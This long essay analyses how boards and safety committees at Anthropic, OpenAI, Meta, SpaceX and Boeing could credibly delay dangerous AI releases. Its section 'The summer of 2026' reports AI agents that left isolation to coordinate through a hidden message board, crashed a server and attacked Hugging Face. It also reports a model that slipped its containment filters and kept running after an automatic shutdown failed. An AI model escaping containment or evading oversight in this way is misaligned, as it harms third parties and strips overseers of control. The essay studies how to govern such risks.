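The balance between the founders and the trust will eventually shift. The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need several years to replace the directors it can vote on. The trust's share has no expiry date, and in Mowshowitz's view the trust will run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone.

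At that point the trust would face public shareholders who hold all the general votes and may be tired of paying for caution. It would no longer have founders who wrote the mission and could protect it, or be tempted to abandon it. The trustees will have been chosen by the successors of Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, in a series of majority votes among three to five people. At each vote, the trustees could pick someone slightly more eminent, or slightly easier to work with, than the last trustee who understood why a model might need to be stopped. The current trustees could make this less likely by reserving one of their five seats, starting with the vacant one, for a specialist in AI safety.

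## OpenAI's safety committee since 2025

OpenAI relies on a committee with a few safety specialists to stop dangerous releases. Its board is mostly conventional, whereas a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

The arrangement dates from October 2025 and followed a year of scrutiny by two states. In 2024, OpenAI had proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She and California's attorney general pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control. The conditions they then set for not opposing the restructuring appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

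### Two boards with nearly the same members

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the company. While it holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, though neither state's conditions describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, amend its governance guidelines or create new shares that vote on directors. This makes it hard for investors to rewrite the rules on who may serve as a director, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's.

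On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, called this rule and the committee's power to halt releases two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But neither state's conditions define what counts as a safety question, so a director who wants to launch on time can argue that another month of testing is a commercial matter.

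The foundation's control is weaker than it looks because the two boards overlap. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed the restructuring, reported in September that every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. So if the company's directors broke a safety promise, nearly everyone with the power to replace them would be one of them. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, and the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver that training. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

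In July 2026 two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that buy enough from OpenAI to be featured as customers on its website. They may still count as independent, because California lets the company's board decide which relationships would compromise a director's judgement. OpenAI had a sensible reason for each appointment, as did the hypothetical lender that recruited a banker when it needed investors.

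### What the committee can see, demand and stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, and its authority covers the whole of OpenAI.

| | What the conditions allow | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| See | The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety. | Whether the committee can get test results that executives have not given the directors |
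| Demand | The committee can require measures to reduce a risk. A contract also gives it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. | Which actions the contract covers, since OpenAI has not published it |
| Stop | The committee can halt the release of a model or system, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. | Whether it can halt training, or use of a model inside the company |

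The committee's power to stop a release that passes OpenAI's own thresholds matters a lot. If an executive interprets "substantial help" with a biological weapon too narrowly, the committee can block the release without having to prove that interpretation wrong.

The committee's right to information is weaker. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, but OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that executives didn't tell them enough. If executives keep a bad test result from the company's board, Kolter won't see it either.

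The foundation could solve this problem with another of its rights. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, models and research that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The committee could therefore ask for testers who report directly to it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Given that view, he probably did not push hard for the foundation to have its own testers.

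It is also uncertain how a release decision reaches the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its main safety policy, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. The committee "provides oversight of these decisions", which could mean only that it reads about them afterwards. The conditions of October 2025 are stronger. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final word on new models. A split vote would delay a launch only if each release needs the committee's approval, as is also the case for Anthropic's board with its empty seat.

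### Why the chair has no vote at the company

Kolter is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. His committee had four members when the Associated Press interviewed him (Fortune, 2025). He said it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health, not just threats to humanity's existence. He is on the committee more for his expertise than for any strong public position on catastrophic risk.

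The attorneys general required the committee's chair to be a voting member of the foundation's board but only an observer on the company's. This leaves Kolter with fewer competing duties, because he never has to vote for a budget that depends on a launch he may later have to stop. The company's directors approve its budget and plan its listing, but must disregard both when deciding questions of safety, which most people would find difficult however sincerely they tried.

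Kolter has no vote when the company's directors hire or dismiss the chief executive, set his pay, or divide computing power between safety research and new products. Those decisions affect how often a dangerous model reaches the committee. If the chief executive ignored the committee, Kolter would have to persuade the foundation's board, where he has one vote, to replace enough of the company's directors, and the new directors would have to dismiss the chief executive.

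OpenAI's safety committee has power only over releases and can't punish anybody, but such a limited power may be easier to use. When the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees feared for their company and their shares. A month's delay threatens neither, so staff would have much less reason to revolt, and a rival would find it harder to hire them away. The committee can therefore probably enforce a small decision.

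The other foundation directors are best placed to overrule the committee. They can reduce its authority if they give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. This requirement should make overruling the committee harder, because state lawyers would examine the details. Both attorneys general say they may go to court if OpenAI doesn't meet the conditions. But the conditions restrict only who may chair the committee, not who else may sit on it. The board could appoint a few agreeable members to outvote the specialists without formally changing the committee's authority.

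### Paul Christiano's appointment as a signal

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. The foundation announced that he would be a "non-voting observer" on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but he does not have the vote at the company that a board member would have.

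If the other four members stayed, the committee now has five, and Christiano and Kolter need one more vote to halt a release.

The choice of Christiano is an unusually clear case of open screening. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" that AI would escape human control, catastrophically and irreversibly, "in the very near term". He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He had publicly criticised the company by the time he took his seat, whereas Agnes Rourke, the invented epidemiologist, would have made excuses for her chief executive. He also understands the technology well enough to notice a poor safety test. Executives who planned to ignore the committee would take a real risk by putting him on it. Outsiders should also learn more from his approval of a release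 than from a banker's.

OpenAI benefits from Christiano's reputation immediately, while any influence he has will come later and may be slight. The mistaken report that he was joining both boards shows how easily the public can believe a company has given up more than it has. Christiano seems to have seen this danger, since he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

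The timing also weakens the signal. Delaware had given OpenAI until late October 2026 to have two foundation directors who did not serve on the company's board. Kolter was one, and Christiano became the second. (California asked for one "current" director besides Kolter. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify.) The appointment also came just after a summer of embarrassing security incidents at OpenAI.

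Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders think OpenAI is equally likely to want a strong committee or only the appearance of one. If a company that wanted a strong committee would appoint someone like Christiano 60% of the time, and one that cared only about appearances would do so 10% of the time, his appointment should raise outsiders' confidence that OpenAI wants a strong committee from 50% to 86%. But a deadline and bad publicity might raise the 10% to 40%, and confidence should then rise only to 60%. OpenAI could have met Delaware's condition with a third banker, however, so the appointment is still some evidence of good intentions.

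Christiano can do several things that would hurt the company. He can vote to halt a release and try to win over two colleagues. He can press the foundation to demand its own testers, or ask for his objections to be recorded in the minutes, where lawyers might later find them, as Musk's lawyers found the messages of 2023. He could also take his concerns to the attorneys general, whose consent relied on OpenAI having told them the truth.

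He could also resign and explain why. This would be most damaging shortly before a listing, when investors would want to know what he had seen. But he can resign only once, and he would lose his access to the company, so the threat works best if executives believe it and he never has to carry it out. Confidentiality would probably limit what he could reveal. OpenAI could also reply that he had always been a pessimist. That reply would be less convincing if he had already approved several releases, so cooperating first could make his resignation more damaging.

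Christiano also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. According to the foundation, he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses some of his help with the tests he knows best.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

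The sworn testimony that the committee has delayed models counts against Weissman's remark that there was no evidence of the nonprofit imposing its values on the business. However, OpenAI had an interest in showing that the nonprofit still mattered, because Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Executives might comply without complaint because they respect the committee, or because a few days' delay makes little difference to them. No public record shows that the committee has ever refused a release outright, or held one back when executives wanted to go ahead.

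### The summer of 2026

The committee's most obvious power is over releases, but OpenAI's worst known failure of 2026 happened during training and testing. In May, some of its AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, began communicating through an improvised message board. Staff noticed this but did not understand its significance. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations, and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and copied some of its private code. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

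It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. That is a reasonable job for it, but its members, who are part-time directors, may also have to examine their own failure to ask questions.

OpenAI then slowed its work twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company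 slowing a model specifically over such concerns. OpenAI said the delay was expensive, but its announcement does not mention the committee.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days, with extra safeguards. If the committee has the final word on releases, it allowed this one, shortly before Christiano joined. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the Preparedness Framework was supposed to specify before any model reached that level. OpenAI had promised in August to revise the framework. The committee was thus judging the release against a policy that everyone agreed was out of date, so its members' own judgement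 mattered more.

OpenAI's other pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it fixed the problem. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a model's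 output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI presented the pause as the company's own decision, and there is no public sign that the committee ordered or requested it. The committee may still have mattered, since executives who expect a committee to demand a pause may announce one first, and a committee that people take seriously may rarely have to use its powers. But executives frightened by a model that had got past their filters would presumably have paused without any committee. The two pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept costly delays, but very weak evidence about what the committee could do if Altman wanted to continue.

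The committee could make its influence much clearer by publishing, after each model's release, a short list of the delays it requested, with dates and reasons. It could leave out anything that would help a hacker. Outsiders would then at least know whether it had ever delayed a launch by more than a few days.

### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing offers a longer record of what a safety committee can change. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety.

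Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings critical risks to their attention, and must not ignore its warnings. Shareholder suits over this duty usually fail early because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. But in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court reasoned that food safety is so central to a company that sells only food that directors can't leave it entirely to managers.

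In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the Boeing suit proceed on similar grounds. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, that the directors had not discussed it regularly, and that executives had no instructions to report on it. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families, because shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf.

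Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety in August 2019. Its first chair, a retired admiral, had been a director since 2009, including during both crashes. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant safety experience and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. These changes gave safety a regular place on the board's agenda and made somebody responsible for it.

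Boeing's factory did not change enough after the company created a safety committee. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had removed it for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. Experts convened by the aviation regulator also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. One accident can't show that the committee was useless, since nobody knows how many others it helped to prevent, but Boeing was still making a basic and potentially deadly mistake more than four years after creating it.

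Boeing's directors lacked information, and a committee only partly fixed that. They seem to have had the right beliefs, since nobody thinks they were indifferent to crashes. OpenAI's directors already have a safety committee, which should help them if shareholders ever accuse them of making no effort at oversight. But after the summer of 2026, they would find it hard to claim they had received no warning.

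Boeing's committee could not have read a report about the missing bolts, because workers had made no record of removing the panel. At OpenAI, employees saw the agents' message board in May but did not understand it, and the company's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack. Kolter was entitled to every safety document that the company's directors received, but there may have been no document about the message board.

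## Boards chosen by founders or inclined towards speed

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and none of its members owes a seat to a controlling shareholder. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder runs the company and holds most of the votes, so he can remove almost any director who opposes him. A director on either board might vote for a quick launch because she thinks fast progress saves lives, or because the founder wants it and she trusts him, so such votes don't by themselves show that the board favours speed.

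### Belief and loyalty

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has sat on Meta's board since 2008, is the clearest example of a director who favours speed, because he has published his reasons. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI down "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from the same year, he dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a "category error". He argued that the greatest risk is China dominating AI instead of the West.

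A director with these beliefs and one who is merely loyal to the founder will vote the same way as long as the founder wants to launch. They will vote differently only if the founder wants to slow down. If Zuckerberg wanted to hold back a finished model for six months after a bad test, for example, a director who agreed with the manifesto should object, while a loyal one would go along. Such disagreements are rare and happen in private, so outsiders seldom learn which kind of director a company has.

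Real directors can also have both traits. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before its annual meeting, discloses that in 2025 the company bought WaveForms AI, a start-up in which Andreessen's firm had a stake. The board decided that this didn't interfere with his judgement, and it may well be right. But he has a business connection to Meta as well as a philosophy.

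Ten other directors sit with Andreessen and Zuckerberg: Peggy Alford, John Arnold, Patrick Collison, John Elkann, Drew Houston, Nancy Killefer, Robert Kimmitt, Charles Songhurst, Dana White and Tony Xu. Several run large companies, but that is little evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. Collison and Songhurst belonged to an advisory group at Meta before they joined the board. Such a group lets executives learn candidates' opinions before they become directors, which would make tacit screening easy, though there is no evidence that Meta used its group this way.

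### What the founders control

| | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's share of the votes | 60.8% in April 2026 | 85.1% before the listing in June 2026 |
| Size of the board | 12, of whom Meta counts 11 as independent | 9 |
| Who elects the directors | All shareholders together, every year | Holders of Class B shares elect a majority, and all shareholders together elect the rest |
| Who can dismiss the founder as chief executive | The board | Holders of Class B shares |

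Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta's shares, but nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

According to Fortune (2026), only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls that vote. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that boards at other founder-led companies usually keep at least the formal power to fire the chief executive. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts Musk's voting control at 85.1%. Selling shares to the public dilutes it somewhat, and fund overseers who objected to the arrangement had put it at 79%. Either figure gives him the majority he needs.

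SpaceX's nine directors include Musk and the company's finance chief, Bret Johnsen. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* also names Randy Glein, Steve Jurvetson, Luke Nosek, Ira Ehrenpreis, Antonio Gracias and the Google executive Donald Harrison. Ehrenpreis and Gracias were on Tesla's board when it negotiated Musk's pay in 2018, which later raised the question of what makes a director independent of him.

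Meta and SpaceX, like Anthropic, count as controlled companies, so Nasdaq exempts them from its usual rules on independent directors. Meta keeps an independent majority anyway, and its board can nominate only people whom a committee of independent directors has recommended. Alford, who chairs that committee, was finance chief of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019. An outsider would want to know about that tie, though it doesn't show that she defers to him. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company intends to use the exemptions.

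In the earlier model of a board that can block a launch, a block holds only if the executives would lose more than they gain by defying it. Founder control removes most of that loss. Unlike Altman, a founder with that control can override his board without an investor willing to hire his staff or employees signing a letter. Directors can still resign in public protest, researchers can leave and regulators can take notice. But putting Paul Christiano on Meta's board would probably change much less than putting him on OpenAI's.

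Giving every Meta share an equal vote wouldn't obviously help with safety either. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg want more power, but there is little sign that they would use it to slow anything down. *Meta AGM Results* (corpgov) reports that a proposal for equal voting won 26.5% in May 2026. Zuckerberg's shares account for most of the opposition, and Meta's attendance figures (2026) imply that more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favour. But a proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI won only 10.2%, or roughly a third of the votes that weren't Zuckerberg's. Without his shares, Andreessen would still have won re-election with 87%.

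### Committees that oversee AI

Until June 2025, one of Meta's board committees had "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation" among its main responsibilities. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave it the power to investigate anything within its remit, with full access to the company's records and staff. Meta then merged the committee's work into a new committee that also oversees the accounts. The new committee's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) lists generative AI as one of several product compliance issues, alongside cybersecurity and young people's wellbeing. It no longer includes the right of full access, and it gives the committee no stated power to stop a release.

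Andreessen sits on a different committee, with Arnold, White and Songhurst, who chairs it. Under Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), the committee advises the board on balancing growth against risk. The charter doesn't mention AI safety. The committee started in June 2025 and met twice that year.

The audit and privacy committee has one power that executives can't ignore. Only a majority of its members can remove the compliance officers Meta must employ for its privacy programme, so the directors could stop managers from firing an officer for bringing bad news. Nobody who tests Meta's models for dangerous capabilities has that protection under the charter. The privacy programme differs in that a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, imposed it on Meta in 2020.

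Even a committee required by a regulator can fail to restrain a founder. In 2018 Musk settled fraud charges over a tweet about Tesla. The settlement required Tesla to create a committee of independent directors to oversee its public statements, and required Musk to get certain posts approved in advance. According to *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), Musk decided which posts needed approval, sent them to an in-house lawyer, waited as long as he thought fit, and posted if he had heard nothing. Robyn Denholm, who chaired Tesla's board, knew this and described it as self-regulation. An AI safety committee at SpaceX would also have to restrain Musk, who now has about four times the share of the votes.

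### How courts judge independence from a founder

In 2003 a Delaware judge, Leo Strine, had to decide whether two Stanford professors were independent enough to investigate their fellow directors at Oracle, a software company. Shareholders had accused four directors, including the founder, Larry Ellison, of selling shares before bad news came out. Oracle put the professors, both new directors, on a committee to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, and they wanted to end the case. One of the accused also taught at Stanford, and Quimbee's *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* notes that the university had received large donations from the accused directors.

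The committee argued that none of this mattered, because the professors had tenure and nobody could punish them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion (Casebriefs summarises the argument). Strine disagreed, because the committee had to prove its independence and "personal or other relationships" can compromise a director, just as money can (quoted in FindLaw's *Fiduciary Fallout*). It was enough that the professors, even if they had done nothing wrong, might find it hard to accuse a colleague and their university's benefactors.

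A founder's board can also pass the test. A later case concerned Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, in which Ellison also had a large stake. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, the trial court found that a special committee had negotiated free of his influence.

Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied similar reasoning to Tesla in January 2024. Tesla's board had given Musk a pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion. He owned only 21.9% of the company, so she had to ask whether he controlled the board's decision in practice. She looked at his position, his ties to the people negotiating for Tesla, and how the negotiation went.

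Gracias had done business with Musk for over 20 years and regularly took holidays with his family. Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known Musk for 15 years. Tesla's top lawyer, who often carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce attorney. McCormick found that three of the eight directors (Gracias, James Murdoch and Musk's brother Kimbal) were beholden to Musk, and that the others acted as if they were. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." McCormick concluded that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the pay plan, and cancelled the plan.

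In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy, and awarded $1 to the shareholder who had sued. The justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty (quoted in Morris James, 2026). Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, complain that the ruling left many questions about controlling shareholders unanswered. The court neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's findings about the directors, which remain the most detailed account of a founder's board at work.

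By then Delaware had changed the law. Since March 2025, a shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect a majority of the board counts as controlling only if he holds at least a third of the votes and has enough managerial power to act like a majority owner. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would no longer be enough. The amended law also presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that she meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to rebut this presumption. A case like the one against the Stanford professors would probably be harder to win today. SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware's tests don't apply to it.

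All of these tests look for ties to a person. McCormick described Musk's belief that humanity must settle Mars to survive, partly because AI might wipe it out, and remarked that such beliefs "are not on trial". That was surely the right approach in a decision about pay. But it means that a director who had never met Musk and agreed with every word he had written about AI would easily pass these tests. So would Agnes Rourke, the invented epidemiologist who reveres her chief executive from a distance.

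The tests also rarely apply to safety decisions. Courts closely examine directors' independence when the founder stands to gain something other shareholders don't, such as a pay package. If a founder rushes out a dangerous model, he and the other shareholders mostly gain or lose together, so a court will normally leave the decision alone.

### The case for directors who favour speed

The best argument for such directors is that delay also harms people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, and that releasing it carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill 50,000 people. Another month of testing would halve that chance. The delay would prevent 250 deaths on average but allow 1,000 others, so a director who blocked the launch would make things worse. Nobody would blame her, because patients who die for want of a treatment don't know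 that it was possible, but a director with Andreessen's beliefs would at least take their deaths into account.

The same calculation shows that the disagreement is about how large a disaster to expect. If the disaster would kill a million people, the month of testing saves 5,000 lives and is easily worth it. Below 200,000 deaths, launching without the extra month is better. Even if two people care about lives equally, one who considers very large disasters a category error will nearly always want to launch, while one who thinks they are likely will nearly always want to wait.

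As noted earlier, stopping prevents less harm when a rival is about to launch. Fewer people would also die as a result of stopping, because the rival's model will presumably help doctors too.

Andreessen's argument about China is harder to assess. If the more cautious country falls behind, decisions about AI may pass to people who care less about safety, in which case a company that stops has made the world more dangerous. This worry is serious, but it is less clear why company directors should be the ones to act on it, since they don't see the intelligence a government sees. The argument also supports building powerful models more than releasing them, as Meta has done with several models that anyone can download, including people in China.

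Founder control could also protect a safety commitment from investor pressure. Meta's board defends the ten-vote shares by saying they allow it and management "to focus on the long term". If Zuckerberg promised to hold back a dangerous model, impatient investors could not force him to release it. Anthropic's founders could use their votes the same way. But nobody could force Zuckerberg to keep the promise either, so its credibility would depend entirely on what he wants at the time.

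Musk's case shows that outsiders can be wrong to take a founder's fear of AI as a promise of caution. McCormick found that Musk sincerely worries that AI could destroy humanity or reduce it to "the equivalent of a house cat". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he founded xAI the same month. These actions may be consistent, since someone who fears AI may want to build it himself rather than leave it to others.

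As the earlier comparison of two boards showed, a decision to stop a model is much stronger evidence of danger when it comes from directors who usually favor going ahead. This is true of directors who believe in speed, but not of those loyal to the founder, because they stop whenever he does and their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own decision. At a company like Meta, the founder would also have to accept the decision. If Zuckerberg and Andreessen agreed to shelve a finished model because of a safety test, everyone else would have good reason to think it was very dangerous.

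### What Meta and xAI promised

Meta, xAI and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta won't release it until safeguards reduce the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" one, Meta will stop developing it. Because of the word "uniquely", an executive could justify continuing development by arguing that a rival's model already offers the same help. Senior managers make these decisions, and the framework gives the board no veto.

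Shareholders also have reason not to take Meta's published goals too literally. Meta warns in its proxy statement that its reports may contain "aspirational goals that are not intended to be promises or guarantees" and may change at any time. Lawyers routinely include such warnings, but this one is quite accurate, because little binds the company to its goals.

Since then, Meta's stated position has, if anything, become more cautious. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued at length for releasing models openly. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He announced both positions himself, and the board played no visible part in either.

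xAI's record is worse. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable purpose. Dropping the status probably made little practical difference, since only shareholders could have enforced it and Musk controlled the company. It does show how easily a controlling founder can remove a commitment from a company's legal form, and how long it can take for anyone to notice.

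In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a finished version within three months. It missed the deadline, released its Grok 4 model in July and published the framework in August. One of the framework's conditions for releasing a model was easy to meet, since it only required the model to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a particular test.

In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, so the board responsible for its safety promises also has to oversee rockets and satellites. As far as anyone outside knows, the directors of Meta, xAI and SpaceX have never delayed a model over safety, objected to a missed deadline or resigned in protest. They may have raised concerns in private, and founders may have listened, but this can't make a promise more credible to people who never hear of it.

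### Promises to investors

Screening for directors who favour speed can make a promise credible in the same way as screening for cautious ones, but the promise is different and is made to different people. Investors who pay for data centres want to know that the company won't leave them idle for a year because of an ambiguous test. An executive can promise this, but he might change his mind if the test result frightened him. A board whose members have publicly called delay a form of killing is more convincing.

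Suppose a company without a controlling founder is raising $10 billion, and investors would lose 30% of their money if it paused for a long time. They estimate a 20% chance of such a pause with a cautious board and a 5% chance with a pro-speed board. Their expected loss is $600 million with the cautious board and $150 million with the pro-speed board, so the pro-speed board is worth $450 million to the company when it raises the money. These numbers are invented, but a pro-speed board would surely help a company raise money, which suggests that companies short of money will be drawn to such directors even if nobody at the company shares their philosophy.

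When a founder holds the votes, the board can't guarantee either a promise to investors to keep going or a promise to the public to stop for safety. Zuckerberg could pause a model over Andreessen's objections as easily as he could launch one over Christiano's, so Meta's investors are relying on him, just as the public is. Where directors do have power, no board can fully reassure both investors and the public, because the more certain investors are that a company won't stop, the less reason the public has to believe that it will.

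## Mixed boards, published rules and outside enforcement

Outsiders can rarely check what a company's directors believe, so a safety promise would be more credible if it depended less on those beliefs. A company could choose directors who disagree with one another, write down in advance what the board must do, or let outsiders punish it for breaking the promise.

### Directors who block what they prefer

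When cautious directors and enthusiasts sit on the same board, each group can check the other's mistakes. They can also paralyse each other, as the bankers and social workers did at the Bolivian lender BancoSol. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) describes how a mixed board may even keep a policy that all its directors consider worse than an available alternative.

In their model, a board votes twice by simple majority, each time choosing between its current policy and one alternative. Every policy has a quality between 0 and 1, which all directors value equally. A policy is worth an extra b to a director if it is of a type she particularly favours. Directors don't have to think about the future at the second vote, so the policy of higher quality wins if no majority shares a favourite type. The directors know this when they vote the first time.

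Suppose a board uses a crude safety test of quality 0.2, and somebody offers a better one of quality 0.6. No director is especially attached to either. But the cautious director hopes that a stricter kind of test will come along next year, and the enthusiast hopes for a quicker kind. The rest of the board will adopt a director's favourite only if it is better than the test then in use. If its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it has an 80% chance of beating the crude test, but only a 40% chance of beating the better one. Each director therefore has a reason to keep the crude test, and on a board with no majority for any one type, they all vote to keep it if

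p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Here p is the chance that a given director's favourite type comes up at the second vote, δ is how much directors care about the second period relative to the first, and v₀ and v₁ are the qualities of the current policy and the alternative. If p is 0.3 and δ is 2, b must be at least 3, which is three times the difference between the worst possible test and the best. Under the same condition, the board would also replace a good test with a bad one, because the bad one is easier to get rid of later.

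In this model, a mixed board serves shareholders well when its directors' biases are small. When biases are large, shareholders may do better with a board whose majority shares one bias, because that majority knows it will get its way later and doesn't need to obstruct. The bias can be a belief instead of a taste, since a director who thinks a policy is much more likely to succeed will vote like one who simply prefers it. People who screen directors for their beliefs look for strong convictions, so a company that put Paul Christiano and Marc Andreessen on the same board would run the greatest risk of deadlock.

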